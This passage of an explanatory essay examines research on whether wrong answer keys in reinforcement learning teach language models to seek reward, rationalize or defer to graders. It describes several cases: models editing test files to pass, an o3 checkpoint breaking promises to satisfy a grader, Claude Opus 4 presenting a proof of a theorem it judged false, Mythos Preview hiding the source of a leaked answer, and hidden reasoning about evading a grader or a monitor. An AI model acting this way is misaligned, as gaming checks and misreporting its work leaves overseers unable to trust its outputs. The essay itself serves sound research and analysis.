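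To separate the two, the researchers changed what models believed about the grader. They had a language model write thousands of documents, such as memos, articles and training manuals, about an imaginary world. In one version, the grader might prefer single quotation marks in computer code while users prefer double ones. They trained one copy of the model on these documents and another copy on a version with the preferences swapped. Then they gave both copies ordinary coding tasks and compared the results:

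gap = log-odds of single quotes when the grader prefers them − log-odds of single quotes when users prefer them

The log-odds of a rate *p* is the natural logarithm of *p* ÷ (1 − *p*). A positive gap means the model's style follows the grader more than the users. The documents described preferences but never showed an AI acting on them, so the model had no behaviour to copy.

Swapping two opposed preferences solved a problem that had spoiled the researchers' early trials. When the documents gave only one party's preference, models tended to assume that other parties shared it. For example, one model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned from the documents that European law favoured a coding style, and concluded that the leadership wanted it too.

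Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints from one training run of OpenAI's o3. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. They compared the grader with users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, European law. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap in the grader's favour grew from the early to the late checkpoints in all three comparisons. The growth was clear on two of the four main tests, but the evidence was mixed on the other two.

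Quotation marks are harmless, so the researchers also tested honesty. In this task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed to finish the work.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader wanted the task done and the leadership wanted honesty | Broke the promise when the preferences were reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

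The late checkpoint followed the grader both toward dishonesty and toward honesty. Its log-odds gap was about 4.2, compared with 0.7 for the early checkpoint. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators, showed the same pattern.

In one printed example, the late checkpoint wrote in its chain of thought that the leadership treated any broken commitment as a failure, but that the grader would run unit tests. It then made the promise and broke it, without reinterpreting the promise or inventing an excuse for breaking it. So a model can follow its grader without rationalizing, and its chain of thought can show what it is doing.

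When the researchers left out the grader and set users against the leadership or European law, the gaps stayed flat or changed comparatively little over the run. Reinforcement learning had made the model more responsive to graders but, on these tests, not noticeably more responsive to users, which counts against the idea that it had acquired a general tendency to please. A model that sides with the grader against the user isn't sycophantic in the usual sense, although it might flatter users if it expected a grader to reward flattery.

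The o3 results don't show that wrong labels caused the change. Højmark and colleagues suspect that outcome-based reinforcement learning in general caused it, because attending to the grader helps a model earn reward under almost any reward function. Training with correct labels could have had the same effect. The evidence comes from one run of one model family. The researchers did check several other explanations, such as later checkpoints absorbing the documents better, but none accounted for the trend.

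### When the check itself is faulty

Two other models come closer to the case of a faulty answer key. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, used RLVR to train versions of gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 on programming problems. Any solution that passed the tests earned the reward, and the models learned to pass by editing the test files. The check was wrong in a way a model could predict and exploit.

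Højmark and colleagues measured how much these models followed the grader's preference between two ways of building a list in code. Averaged over the three opposing parties, the difference between the two copies rose from 33 percentage points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the version that cheated. For Kimi K2.5, it rose from 2 to 15. The invented documents never mentioned editing tests, so the models rewarded for cheating on one kind of task also deferred more to the grader on an unrelated question of style.

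Of these results, this is the strongest evidence that a faulty check teaches a general habit. But the comparison was with the models before any of this training. Without a third version, trained for as long on tests it couldn't edit, we can't tell how much of the change came from the faulty check and how much from reinforcement learning on code. Cheating by editing a test file also requires a model to detect the test, whereas a model can earn the reward for answering 48 by failing to halve the product, without representing a grader.

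The effect of ordinary RLVR may not be universal either. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the o3 finding on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after RLVR, but did not find the effect. Olmo may not have become a reward-seeker, or the method may not have worked on it. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training recipe many times before the method worked reliably, and they warn that a null result on a new model could mean that the method failed.

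### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

Whether such a habit spreads may depend on how varied the training tasks are. In a simplified mathematical model of training, a general habit such as reward-seeking can win out over skills that work on only one kind of task if the tasks are varied enough.

As a rough example, suppose a developer has enough compute for 10,000 updates, split evenly among kinds of task. With 10 kinds, the skills specific to each get 1,000 updates, but with 1,000 kinds they get only 10. A habit that helps on every task, such as asking what the grader will check, can gain from all 10,000 updates in either case, provided it improves the reward and carries over from one task to another. If the model already solves every problem and the labels are correct, asking what the grader will check doesn't increase the reward.

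Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, gives a formal framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. A reward function can promote a trait it doesn't mention. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) demonstrates this in a simulation where GRPO trains a table of action probabilities. The reward depended only on an action's quality, but the researchers made a second trait correlate with quality. That trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative. If none of the actions displayed a trait, training could not change how common it was, just as a wrong label has no effect if the model never produces it.

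The researchers tracked these changes with the Price equation from evolutionary biology, which relates the change in a trait to its covariance with success. Suppose two of eight rollouts on the triangle problem end in the labeled answer, 48, and both speculate about what the question's author wanted. One of the other six also speculates but answers 24. With the GRPO advantages of +1.73 and −0.58, the covariance between speculating and advantage is (2 × 1.73 − 0.58) ÷ 8, or about +0.36. The update therefore tends to increase speculation, although nobody decided to reward it.

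Speculation of this kind is perhaps the most plausible way for a wrong answer key to teach a broader habit. The question about 14 bags and 28 cookies asks for the number of bags, but its stored answer is 2. A model that takes the question literally answers 14, while one that considers what the writer probably meant might infer that they wanted the number of cookies per bag, and answer 2. The same approach helps with badly written questions, which Vendrow and colleagues found far more often than wrong labels in simple word problems. It also works in any subject, unlike a false formula for the area of a triangle.

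Guessing what someone meant is usually the right thing for an assistant to do. It becomes a problem when the model has identified the question as clear and the expected answer as wrong, but gives that answer anyway. A reward for matching the stored answer doesn't distinguish between the two cases. It isn't yet known whether real answer keys contain enough predictable errors to teach models to give answers they have identified as wrong.

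### Training on wrong answers and bad characters

Training a model toward wrong answers can also worsen its behaviour in other areas, for reasons that have little to do with pleasing anyone. In "emergent misalignment", training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave harmfully in unrelated areas. OpenAI's study *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found that training on narrow sets of incorrect answers in many fields could cause it. The effect also occurred in reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning and in models with no safety training.

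The study traced the effect to features (patterns of internal activity) associated with misaligned characters. A feature for a "toxic persona" was especially influential. Strengthening the misaligned features made a model behave worse, and weakening them made it behave better. The effect apparently arises because a model learns many characters from human writing, and training on bad answers brings out the characters who would give them.

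Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found a similar pattern in four open-weight models. Misalignment training strengthened features related to sarcasm, deception, manipulation and jailbreak personas (characters that users invent to get around a model's rules). It weakened features related to safety and the model's identity as an assistant. Adjusting single features could make well-behaved models give misaligned responses up to 62% of the time, and could return misaligned models to nearly their original rates of misalignment. When the researchers searched a million web documents for the sources of these features, they found recurring stories about villains and domination.

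These experiments directly support a mechanism by which bad training in one subject spreads to others, but that mechanism doesn't obviously explain sycophancy. A sarcastic villain would be more likely to mock the student who answered 48 than to agree with them. Deception and manipulation could include flattery, but a model could become much more deceptive without becoming more agreeable.

An ordinary answer key also gives a model less reason to adopt the character of someone who gives bad answers. That character fits training data made up only of bad answers, but if 95% of the labels are right, it loses most of the reward. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* also found that small amounts of harmless training data, even on unrelated subjects, could reverse the misalignment. The correct labels in an answer key might have a similar protective effect, although occasional wrong labels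 that look like innocent mistakes may never cause misalignment in the first place.

### A bad habit from correct answers

A model can also learn to game its tests even when every answer it trains on is correct. In a small experiment, researchers gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems along with the tests for each solution, including one that was deliberately wrong. The model could pass the wrong test only by cheating, for example by adding a special case that returned the wrong result for that input. The faulty test resembled a mislabeled problem, except that the model could see the label.

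The experiment had four steps:

1. The researchers told the model to pass the tests even if it had to cheat, and it cheated in 28% of its solutions.
2. They generated several solutions to each problem, discarded every one that cheated, and checked what remained by hand. This left 146 honest solutions, each with the reasoning before it.
3. They removed the instruction to cheat and trained the model on these solutions.
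4. They tested it on new problems of the same kind.

The trained model cheated more than the original, although none of the solutions it trained on involved cheating. When the researchers left the instruction in place during training, the same kind of solutions made the model cheat less.

The likely explanation is the reasoning that came with the honest solutions. About half of these reasoning traces mentioned the tests, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% noted that a test was wrong. On a problem that asked for the smallest of three numbers, the model noticed that the expected result was wrong and considered adding a special case, but then wrote the correct program. Training on that text reinforced the thought of cheating as well as the decision not to cheat. Since the original model didn't cheat often, the extra thoughts of cheating seem to have had more effect than the extra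 practice in being honest.

Training on the same data made GPT-4o cheat more, but it made GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already cheated a lot, cheat less. For every model, though, removing the instruction led to more cheating than leaving it in. The researchers didn't train a version on the programs alone, without the reasoning, which would have been the clearest test of their explanation. They used supervised training, and they think this procedure is almost certainly not why leading models cheat.

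Still, the experiment shows that a model can learn a bad habit even when the answer key is correct. The habit may depend on which thoughts accompany the rewarded answers. In tests that Højmark and colleagues designed to reveal reward-seeking, the two o3 checkpoints they examined reasoned explicitly about graders in 30% to 32% of transcripts. If a model reasons this way during training, every rewarded rollout with such reasoning reinforces it, whether the label is right or wrong. Correcting every label would stop training from rewarding wrong answers, but it would still reward thinking about the grader when that thinking accompanies a correct answer.

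### The missing test for transfer

None of these results shows that training on mislabeled problems leads to sycophancy. The experiments with corrupted answer keys measured accuracy. Sharma and colleagues studied human preferences, and Højmark and colleagues measured deference to graders. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* has the most similar training, since it involved incorrect answers and reinforcement learning, but it traced broad misalignment. Howe and Carroll's models learned to argue for a preferred option, but the type of option was the same in training and in the tests.

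The models from Zhu and Kang's database experiment would be good for testing this, because they already come in matched pairs, one trained on the original examples and one on the corrected ones. One could ask both models in a pair questions from other subjects, object to their correct answers, and count how often each changes its answer. The objections should come from a user in some conversations and from a grader in others, since the o3 results suggest that a model can become more responsive to one without becoming more responsive to the other.

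A model trained on the original examples might give in to objections more often only because it had fewer correct labels and learned less. The test would therefore also need a third model, trained only on the examples that were correctly labeled from the start. If this model resisted objections as well as the one trained on the corrected set, while the one trained on the original set gave in more often, the wrong labels would be the likely cause.

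## What has been seen in the training of deployed models

Most training experiments so far have used small models, and the researchers usually planted the errors. Anthropic has published transcripts from the training and internal use of its Claude models in which the faulty problems were accidental. The company chose which individual cases to publish, so they can't establish how often anything happens. But these models are much stronger than most of those in the experiments, so they are more likely to derive a correct result that the label contradicts.

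### A model that kept writing 48

The triangle example comes from a training transcript in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6. In the original problem, the model derived −½S = −12, where S is the area, so the answer is 24. The label was wrong, and the model had received a higher reward in training for answering 48.

After writing the equation, the model wrote S = 48 and called that result interesting. It redid the multiplication, got 24 and confirmed it, but then gave 48 as its final answer. It wrote that it kept writing 48 by accident, apologized, insisted in capital letters that the answer was 24, and wrote 48 again. Eventually it blamed a demon and wrote that it would answer 48 because its fingers were possessed. Its final solution derived 24 from the equation, then gave the area as 48 square centimetres on the next line.

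Anthropic calls this behaviour answer thrashing. The company had also seen it while training Claude Opus 4.5, and often found that the model had trained on the problem with a wrong label. Anthropic did not see it in ordinary pilot use and expects it to be rare outside training. That makes sense if the cause is a memory of particular problems, since few users will ask one of them.

The company discusses thrashing mainly as a question of model welfare, because internal features related to panic and frustration were active in some of the transcripts. When interviewed, Opus 4.6 suggested that being compelled to act against its own computation could be a bad experience, if it has experiences at all.

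### Finding the 48 before the calculation

Anthropic examined the model's internal activity on the triangle transcript in two ways. The first was an attribution graph, which maps which features inside a network contributed to a particular output, and through which other features. Anthropic traced the answer "48" back to a "say 48" feature that was already active while the model was processing the problem statement.

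The other tool was an activation oracle, a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words. Anthropic applied it to a token from the problem statement. Its output referred to recognizing a classic geometry problem and included the words "the standard answer is 48".

An oracle generates text like any other language model, so its exact wording may be unreliable, and "standard answer" could be an embellishment. However, the two methods work differently, and both found 48 before the model had calculated anything, so an arithmetic mistake can't be the whole explanation. The model might instead have been guessing what the answer key contained, but the oracle's output suggests that the model recognized a familiar problem, and there is no mention of a grader or a key in the printed transcript.

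It is less clear how the memory formed, since the model's first answer of 48 must have come from something other than the reward, such as a slip or a web page with the same mistake. Anthropic could learn more by repeating both analyses on a checkpoint from before the model trained on this problem. If "say 48" were already active there, the reward would have strengthened an existing memory instead of creating one.

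### Thrashing without a wrong label

Two months later, Anthropic revised its explanation in the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it released only to selected partners. It estimated that thrashing occurred in about 0.01% of training transcripts, around 70% less often than with Opus 4.6. That would put the rate for Opus 4.6 at roughly one transcript in 3,000. Mythos Preview usually recovered and gave the correct response, but occasionally it gave up and returned an empty answer.

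The model also thrashed over things like variable names in code, so wrong labels did not explain every case. *Answer Thrashing*, an online summary of the published examples, describes one in which the model tried to type "UseDefaultIfEmpty" and repeatedly produced "UseFieldNameByDefault". In a numerical example, the model kept writing 81.0 milliwatts although it had concluded that the answer was 405 or 810. Anthropic now thinks that memorized sequences can cause thrashing whether or not they are answers.

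Thrashing alone therefore doesn't show that a label is wrong. The evidence is better in the triangle case, because Anthropic knew that the label was wrong and that the model had earned reward for matching it. But "not always" could mean that wrong labels cause most thrashing or only a little of it.

The fall in frequency is also hard to interpret. Before training Mythos Preview, Anthropic screened its training tasks for loopholes and for mismatches between the prompt and the reward. It fixed many faults but missed some. Cleaner data or fewer passes over each problem could have reduced thrashing. The newer model might also have become better at producing the word it intended. Or some of the conflicts may have continued without showing in the text, in which case the wrong labels could be doing as much harm as before.

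### Memory without an excuse

The triangle case is good evidence that rewarding a wrong label can lead a strong model to give the wrong answer even after it has derived the right one. It supports the first of the three claims, that the wrong answer becomes more likely on the trained problem.

The transcript counts against the second claim, that the reasoning turns into a justification. In the printed parts, the model never reinterprets the question or invents a reason to double the area. The closest it comes to a false step is the early "S = 48", which it soon checks and rejects. Opus 4.6 wrote complaints about the answer but left the equation alone, whereas in the correct-then-fudge solutions a model added a bogus step to make the arithmetic reach the wrong answer.

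A model that has memorized 48 strongly enough can reach it without an excuse. On thousands of correctly labeled problems, noticing and correcting a slip raises the reward, so training should have given the model a strong habit of catching its own errors. Applying that habit to an answer it couldn't stop writing would explain why it complained instead of making an excuse.

The internal evidence fits this explanation. Anthropic found that a feature related to admitting errors, usually errors of speech or typing, was active in many thrashing transcripts. The model seems to have been processing 48 as a typing mistake rather than a conclusion to defend.

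The reward doesn't favour this candour, because it reinforces a response that objects to 48 but still gives it as the final answer just as much as one that argues for 48 without objection.

### Quieter failures

Reviewers are more likely to notice thrashing than a successful rationalization, because text in capital letters and talk of demons stand out. A rollout that confidently argues for the wrong label, 48, looks like an ordinary solution, and anyone who checks only whether its answer matches the label will count it as correct. The published cases could therefore be a small and unrepresentative sample of the effects of wrong labels.

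Suppose, to use a made-up figure, that 1% of training transcripts were attempts at mislabeled problems. Even if wrong labels caused all the thrashing in Mythos Preview, at most one in a hundred of those attempts would contain any. In the rest, the model might have given the right answer, made an ordinary mistake, recalled the wrong answer without comment, or rationalized it. We can't infer the proportions of these outcomes from the rate of thrashing.

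Anthropic's review of training was broad but suited to finding odd behaviour. For Mythos Preview, it sampled several hundred thousand transcripts, used Claude Opus 4.6 to summarize them, and rated each summary for surprising or concerning conduct. Researchers then read summaries and related transcripts. The summaries might omit something as brief as a two-line argument that a question means a parallelogram.

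Anthropic also tested part of its training monitor on realistic examples of reward hacking, or earning a reward by unintended means. The monitor caught about 90% of the hacks often enough that the company would have treated them as a severe issue. One hack it did not reliably catch was a model stating a wrong answer so confidently that a grader model accepted it. A program that compares answers with a label can't be swayed by confidence, but a transcript of this hack would look much the same as a confident argument for a wrong label.

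Still, Anthropic saw Mythos Preview silently reinterpret problems that it judged to contain typos, make up missing input data, and use narrow arguments about wording to get around an explicit constraint, each in at least a few training transcripts. Silent reinterpretation is the closest of these to the parallelogram excuse, but the company did not report whether any of the reinterpreted problems had wrong labels.

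In July 2026, Anthropic reported that a review of a later model, Claude Opus 5, had found a "surprising number" of cases in which the model confidently stated an answer that it was unsure of. Overconfidence isn't rationalization, but these cases show that reviewers can find failures that are not obvious from the text.

Anthropic examined Mythos Preview's internals and found evidence that, in a small number of training episodes, the model was reasoning about how a grader would score its work without mentioning this in its chain of thought. In one episode, the hidden reasoning was about how to keep the grader from noticing certain actions.

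The other rollouts on the triangle problem may be the best place to look for rationalization. Training had rewarded the model for answering 48, so some rollouts must have ended with that answer, and some of those may have involved no struggle. If "say 48" was active from the start of a rollout that then argued calmly for 48, the objection would hold in at least one case.

### A proof of a false theorem

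The clearest example of a Claude model arguing for something it had judged false is a year older than the Mythos Preview review. In May 2025, Anthropic described training episodes in which it had accidentally set Claude Opus 4 an impossible task. In the printed case, the model had to prove, in a language called Lean that lets a computer check every step, that all real numbers x, y and z satisfy

6(xy + yz + zx) ≤ (x + y + z)(x + y + z + √(3(x² + y² + z²)))

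The model found a counterexample by setting x, y and z to −1. The left side is then 18, and the right side is −3 × (−3 + 3), which is 0. The inequality does hold whenever x + y + z is zero or more, so whoever wrote the problem probably left out a condition.

In its chain of thought, Opus 4 repeatedly concluded that the theorem was false. It considered giving the user the counterexample, and also considered using a Lean command that leaves a gap in the proof and adding a comment that the theorem appeared to be false. It dropped the comment because the user might not like it. The final response gave what Anthropic calls a plausible-looking proof attempt and did not mention the counterexample.

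This is much closer to rationalization than thrashing is. The model had reached one conclusion but argued for the opposite one, apparently because the user had asked for it and seemed confident. The behavior also resembles sycophancy.

But the faulty problem probably didn't teach the model to do this. Lean rejects invalid steps, so if the reward depended on Lean accepting the proof, every attempt at this theorem scored zero and the model learned nothing from it. Opus 4 must have learned the tendency elsewhere, perhaps from problems where an attempt is always worth more than a refusal. On a mislabeled problem, by contrast, the false conclusion earns a reward, which could strengthen such a tendency.

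Anthropic found similar behaviour in an early version of Mythos Preview, which it tested before allowing wide internal use. The model sometimes knowingly submitted incorrect proofs of difficult mathematics. In another transcript, Mythos Preview tried to prove an inequality that could not be proved as stated, and soon saw that the problem lacked necessary information. After failing to find a general proof, it set the free variables to zero, which made the inequality trivial, and tried 56 versions of that approach. It then confidently presented an incorrect proof. Opus 4 had written that it was certain the theorem was false, but it is harder to judge whether Mythos Preview still regarded its proof as inadequate when it presented it.

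### Hiding where an answer came from

An earlier version of Mythos Preview was working on an estimation task for an Anthropic employee, with instructions not to read certain database records because they contained the correct answer. While fixing an unrelated problem, it ran an overly broad search that returned the answer. The model submitted that number without disclosing its source. It also widened the confidence interval, reasoning that the range should look "tight but not implausibly tight".

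Anthropic found no sign of ill intent in the model's activations while the model was writing the search, so the leak was probably an accident. Once the answer had appeared, features related to cheating became active. When the model described its actions as unintentional, the active features included one for rationalizing theft. A tool similar to the activation oracle described momentum toward self-justification, and later a wish to avoid appearing to have known the true value.

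The model looked up the answer and then presented it as an estimate. A rationalization similarly misrepresents how an answer was reached. However, the answer was right, so the model misled only about its source. This happened in an internal coding session, not in training on a wrong label. Such cover-ups were also rare. Anthropic's monitoring found clear ones in fewer than one in a million transcripts from Claude Code, its programming tool, and none in the final version of the model.

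In their chains of thought, Opus 4 and Mythos Preview each wrote down what they were doing, but they left it out of what they submitted. Someone reading only the submitted work would have seen a proof attempt or a careful estimate. In the triangle transcript, by contrast, even the final solution included both 24 and 48.

### When the reward could see the reasoning

All of this relies on chains of thought being reasonably faithful to the model's reasoning, and training may have made them less so. Anthropic meant to keep Claude's chains of thought out of the reward calculation, but because of errors, some were passed to the reward code.

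One error affected less than 0.01% of the training episodes for Opus 4.6. These episodes came disproportionately late in training, and all involved simulated requests for long reports on topics related to misuse. Anthropic reported in April 2026 that another error affected about 8% of the episodes for Mythos Preview. Those episodes involved operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and mathematics tasks. The same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

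Opus 4 had a similar exposure. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* ("CoT" means chain of thought) attributes it to unclear priorities about whether to avoid such exposure. The confound therefore applies to every model whose transcripts appear here in detail.

Exposing the reasoning to the reward code makes no difference if the code only compares the final answer with a label. But in some cases the code included preference models, and one that reads the reasoning may well score a tidy argument above a page of thrashing. That would tend to make thrashing rarer and smooth justifications more common. The thrashing that remained is still fairly good evidence of a conflict, because any such pressure would have discouraged it. The lack of visible excuses is weaker evidence that the model made none. If the triangle problem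 was not among the exposed tasks, any effect on it would have had to carry over from tasks that were.

Redwood Research argues that the exposures significantly reduce confidence that Claude's reasoning would reveal an intention to misbehave. But it guesses that the reasoning reveals less than it might mainly because Claude doesn't strongly distinguish its reasoning from its responses, so rewards for good-looking responses also shape the reasoning. A model can also inherit habits of concealment from its predecessors. Anthropic started Opus 4.6 off on reasoning transcripts from earlier Claude models, mostly Opus 4.5.

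There is some evidence that Opus 4.6 is less open in its reasoning than Opus 4.5. In one test, a model must complete a harmful side task without arousing a monitor's suspicion. Opus 4.5 mentioned the secret task in its reasoning 74% of the time, and Opus 4.6 did so 26% of the time. Because the instructions called for secrecy, the test measures what a model can conceal when told to more than what it conceals by default.

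Anthropic has little confidence that any leading model gives a complete account of its reasoning. It claims more narrowly that if working through several steps in writing improves Mythos Preview's performance, those steps are probably legible in the text. If so, a long calculation is unlikely to stay hidden from the reader, but recalling a memorized 48 requires no calculation. The narrower claim doesn't rule out that a model could have the answer before it writes a word and then write an unrelated argument.

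## Do consistency checks help?

Having experts rework every training problem would be expensive, so researchers have looked for automatic ways to catch wrong labels and bad reasoning. Many of these methods check for inconsistencies between a model's attempts at the same problem, between the reasoning in an attempt and its final answer, or between the model's answers to a question with and without a hint. Comparing attempts can lead to a corrected label. The other two checks leave the label unchanged and are meant to improve the model's reasoning or its response to pressure.

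### Letting the model outvote the answer key

Yang and colleagues built a method called Online Label Refinement on early correctness coherence, the tendency of accuracy on mislabeled problems to rise early in training along with the rest. If the right answer is gaining ground even where the label is wrong, a program can watch for it and change the label:

1. On each pass through the training data, the program records the model's most common answer to the problem and the share of attempts that gave it.
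2. After a few passes (waiting for five generally worked best), it fits a straight line to those shares. The line must rise by more than a set amount per pass, and 0.05 generally worked best.
3. The most common answer on the current pass must also be the one that has come out on top most often so far.
4. If the answer meets both conditions, the program rewards attempts that match it. Otherwise it goes on using the stored label.

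Suppose the label for the triangle is 48, and the model gives the correct answer, 24, in 4, 5, 5, 6 and 7 of its eight attempts on the first five passes. The share of 24s rises from 0.5 to 0.875, and the fitted line has a slope of about 0.09. Since 24 was the most common answer on every pass, the program replaces the label 48 with 24. On a pass with seven 24s and one 48, the new label changes the advantage of the lone 48 from +2.65 to −2.65.

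Yang and colleagues tested this on 800 mathematics problems with Qwen3-4B-Base, which averaged 24.8% on six mathematics benchmarks before training. Here are the averages after training, without and with the corrections:

| Share of labels wrong | Active wrong labels | Inactive wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 38.2 → 44.0 | 44.5 → 44.9 |
| 30% | 37.0 → 38.7 | 38.7 → 44.4 |
| 50% | 35.5 → 41.9 | 36.1 → 44.9 |
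| 70% | 35.0 → 37.2 | 36.8 → 38.9 |
| 90% | 21.7 → 25.1 | 36.2 → 37.4 |

The method helped in every row, by an average of 3.9 points for active labels and 3.6 for inactive ones. But with active labels, the gain was more than three times as large at 10% and 50% as at 30%. Nothing in the method explains this difference, so chance probably accounts for some of it. A larger test with 4,000 problems, half of them mislabeled, gave gains of 3.6 and 5.6 points.

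More than 90% of the answers the program selected were right. Without either of the two conditions, accuracy was about 20 points lower. But the program selected an answer for only a little over 40% of the problems, and many mislabeled problems kept their wrong labels.

Older methods for noisy data did much worse. A common method in classification trusts the examples on which a model's loss is small, because the model already fits them. With half of the labels wrong and active, this method lowered the average to 18.1%, below the untrained model's. In RLVR the loss is also small when all attempts at a problem earn the same reward, so the method mostly selects problems the model can't learn from.

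### A confident model may keep the wrong label

The conditions depend only on how often the model gives an answer, not on whether it is right. If the model had given 48 in 4, 5, 5, 6 and 7 of its attempts, the slope would be the same, and the program would replace a correct label of 24 with 48. Yang and colleagues prove that the risk of choosing a wrong answer falls exponentially with the number of attempts, but they assume that the right answer is the model's most likely answer. If 48 is the most likely answer instead, more attempts make the program more likely to choose it.

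The slope condition causes a different problem for strong models. If a model answers 24 in all eight attempts on every pass, that answer's share stays flat, so the program leaves the label at 48. The label has no effect until an attempt happens to end in 48, which then gets the full +2.65. As Yang and colleagues write the rule, a corrected label can also revert once the answer's share levels off. A developer could presumably fix both problems by accepting answers whose share is already high. As it stands, the method suits a model that is still learning the subject better than one that already knows how to find the area of a triangle and might learn to override that knowledge.

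It also has to act early. Once training has made 48 the usual answer, the vote will support the faulty key.

### What happens when votes replace labels

Some researchers have removed the stored labels and rewarded each attempt for matching the majority answer, which shows the effect of rewarding agreement alone.

*Co-RL* (2026) analyses a simplified case with one right answer and one wrong one. If *p* is the model's chance of giving the right answer, then *p* changes at a rate of

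learning rate × p(1 − p) × G(p)

where G, the average push from the vote, is positive when *p* is above one half and negative when it is below. A model that starts at 0.55 drifts toward 1, and one that starts at 0.45 drifts toward 0. In a group with five 48s and three 24s, for instance, each 48 has an advantage of +0.77 and each 24 has −1.29. With many possible answers the favourite can win with less than half of the votes, and *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that its probability then goes to 1 as training proceeds, whether or not it is true.

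*From the Inside Out* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on contest problems from AIME 2024, once with correct labels and once with majority votes as labels. The model's attempts came to agree with one another much faster with majority votes, and the paper concludes that voting favours consistent wrong answers. *Co-rewarding* (2025) found that the accuracy of the majority vote dropped sharply during training in three Qwen models. Accuracy stayed stable when training also used rephrased questions, which fits the idea that a mistake shared across attempts is harder to sustain when the wording changes.

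In Rahman and colleagues' runs, only the Qwen models with extra mathematical pretraining improved when rewarded for matching the majority vote. A general 3-billion-parameter Qwen model improved at science for a while, then collapsed after 500 steps as its answers converged on one output. That helps explain how one model could calculate 68.4 grams of sugar and still answer 0. If every attempt ends in 0, they all agree, and the reasoning before the answer no longer affects the reward. So rewarding agreement can itself teach a model to write one result and answer another.

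The number of training problems seems to matter too. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) cites a finding that training on up to 128 problems was stable, while training on 512 or more consistently led to reward hacking. It attributes this to updates on one problem shifting the answers to others. In its experiments, removing the direction that the updates shared prevented collapse entirely, and restoring it caused collapse. This complicates label correction, because updates must also carry over between problems for correct labels to make up for wrong ones.

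*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) argues that majority votes can replace verified answers under some conditions, and that one should check whether the voting errors across a whole batch of problems share a component. Unrelated errors may largely cancel out, but errors from omitting the factor of one half in every triangle-area problem would add up. A model can also learn to predict errors that follow a pattern, so majority votes are least reliable when rationalization is most likely.

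Online Label Refinement is partly protected from these problems because it keeps most of the stored labels. With half of the labels wrong and active, it scored 41.9% on the mathematics benchmarks, compared with 36.9% for majority votes alone. But on three tests outside mathematics, majority votes alone scored higher, with 57.7% compared with 53.9%.

### Does the reasoning lead to the answer?

A vote takes no account of the reasoning, but the two measures that Yu and colleagues used in their study of outcome rewards do.

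The first, causal importance, comes from their test of cutting the reasoning short. It uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence to compare the model's probability of giving its answer at each cut with its probability at the end, then averages the results over all the cuts. The divergence is 0 when the two probabilities are equal and at most 0.69 (with natural logarithms).

The second, sufficiency, tests whether the reasoning is clear enough to understand without the question. The researchers delete the final answer wherever it appears in the reasoning, give the rest to another model, GPT-4o-mini, and ask it for the answer twice, once with the question and once without it. The reasoning scores 1 if the two answers match and 0 otherwise.

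Outcome rewards lowered each score on nearly half of the tasks. Final scores correlated with starting scores (0.40 for importance and 0.62 for sufficiency), and tasks that started with low scores rarely improved.

Showing the model good explanations before reinforcement learning helped a lot. For eight kinds of task on which both scores had ended near zero, the researchers first trained the model to imitate explanations by OpenAI's o3-mini, with the final answers left out. Without this step, importance fell to about 0.05 during reinforcement learning, sufficiency fell below 0.1, and accuracy stalled at around 30%. With 64 examples, importance reached about 0.4 and sufficiency about 0.65. The larger sets of examples also raised accuracy, to between 50% and 63%.

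Yu and colleagues then tried adding one score or the other to the outcome reward, without any examples to imitate. Raising one score generally raised the other, and accuracy stayed about the same. A model could inflate its sufficiency score by restating the question in its reasoning, but the gains remained when the researchers removed any paraphrase of the question before scoring. On tasks where the model started with almost no accuracy, the added rewards did not reliably help it find right answers.

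These are encouraging results for anyone who wants to read a model's reasoning, but the labels in these experiments were correct.

### How the importance reward could favour an excuse

With a wrong label, the same bonus might make rationalization worse. Suppose a model usually answers correctly that the triangle's area is 24, and gives the wrong label, 48, a 2% chance before it interprets the shape as a parallelogram and a 95% chance afterwards. If that interpretation comes about 70% of the way through the reasoning, the importance score is about 0.38.

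| Rollout | Matches the label, 48 | Importance | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derives 24 and answers 24 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Derives 24, then answers 48 for no stated reason | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Derives 24, decides the question means a parallelogram, answers 48 | 1 | 0.38 | 1.38 |

Only the excuse changed the model's answer. The honest derivation scores 0 for importance because the model already gave 24 a high probability, and the unexplained 48 scores 0 because it was as unlikely at the end of the reasoning as at the start.

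Suppose a group has six honest attempts, one that justifies 48 with an excuse, and one that gives 48 without explanation. An outcome reward alone would give both 48s an advantage of +1.73. With the bonus, the excuse would get +2.07 and the unexplained 48 would get +1.34. This calculation uses invented probabilities, and nobody has run the experiment. But the bonus rewards reasoning that changes the answer, so it would also reward a successful excuse.

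Sufficiency is harder to predict. A reader that sees only the argument about a parallelogram would guess 48. If it also sees the question, it might use the triangle and guess 24, which would give the excuse a score of 0, or it might follow the excuse and guess 48 again. A response that abruptly changes its answer could also pass, because the printed formula compares the reader's two guesses with each other, not with the model's answer. If the reasoning gives an area of 24 and the model then answers 48, the reader would guess 24 both times, for a score of 1.

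A developer would therefore want to know whether the labels were correct before rewarding either measure. A very low importance score on a problem is still useful for monitoring, because it suggests that the model is reciting an answer.

### Asking again without the hint

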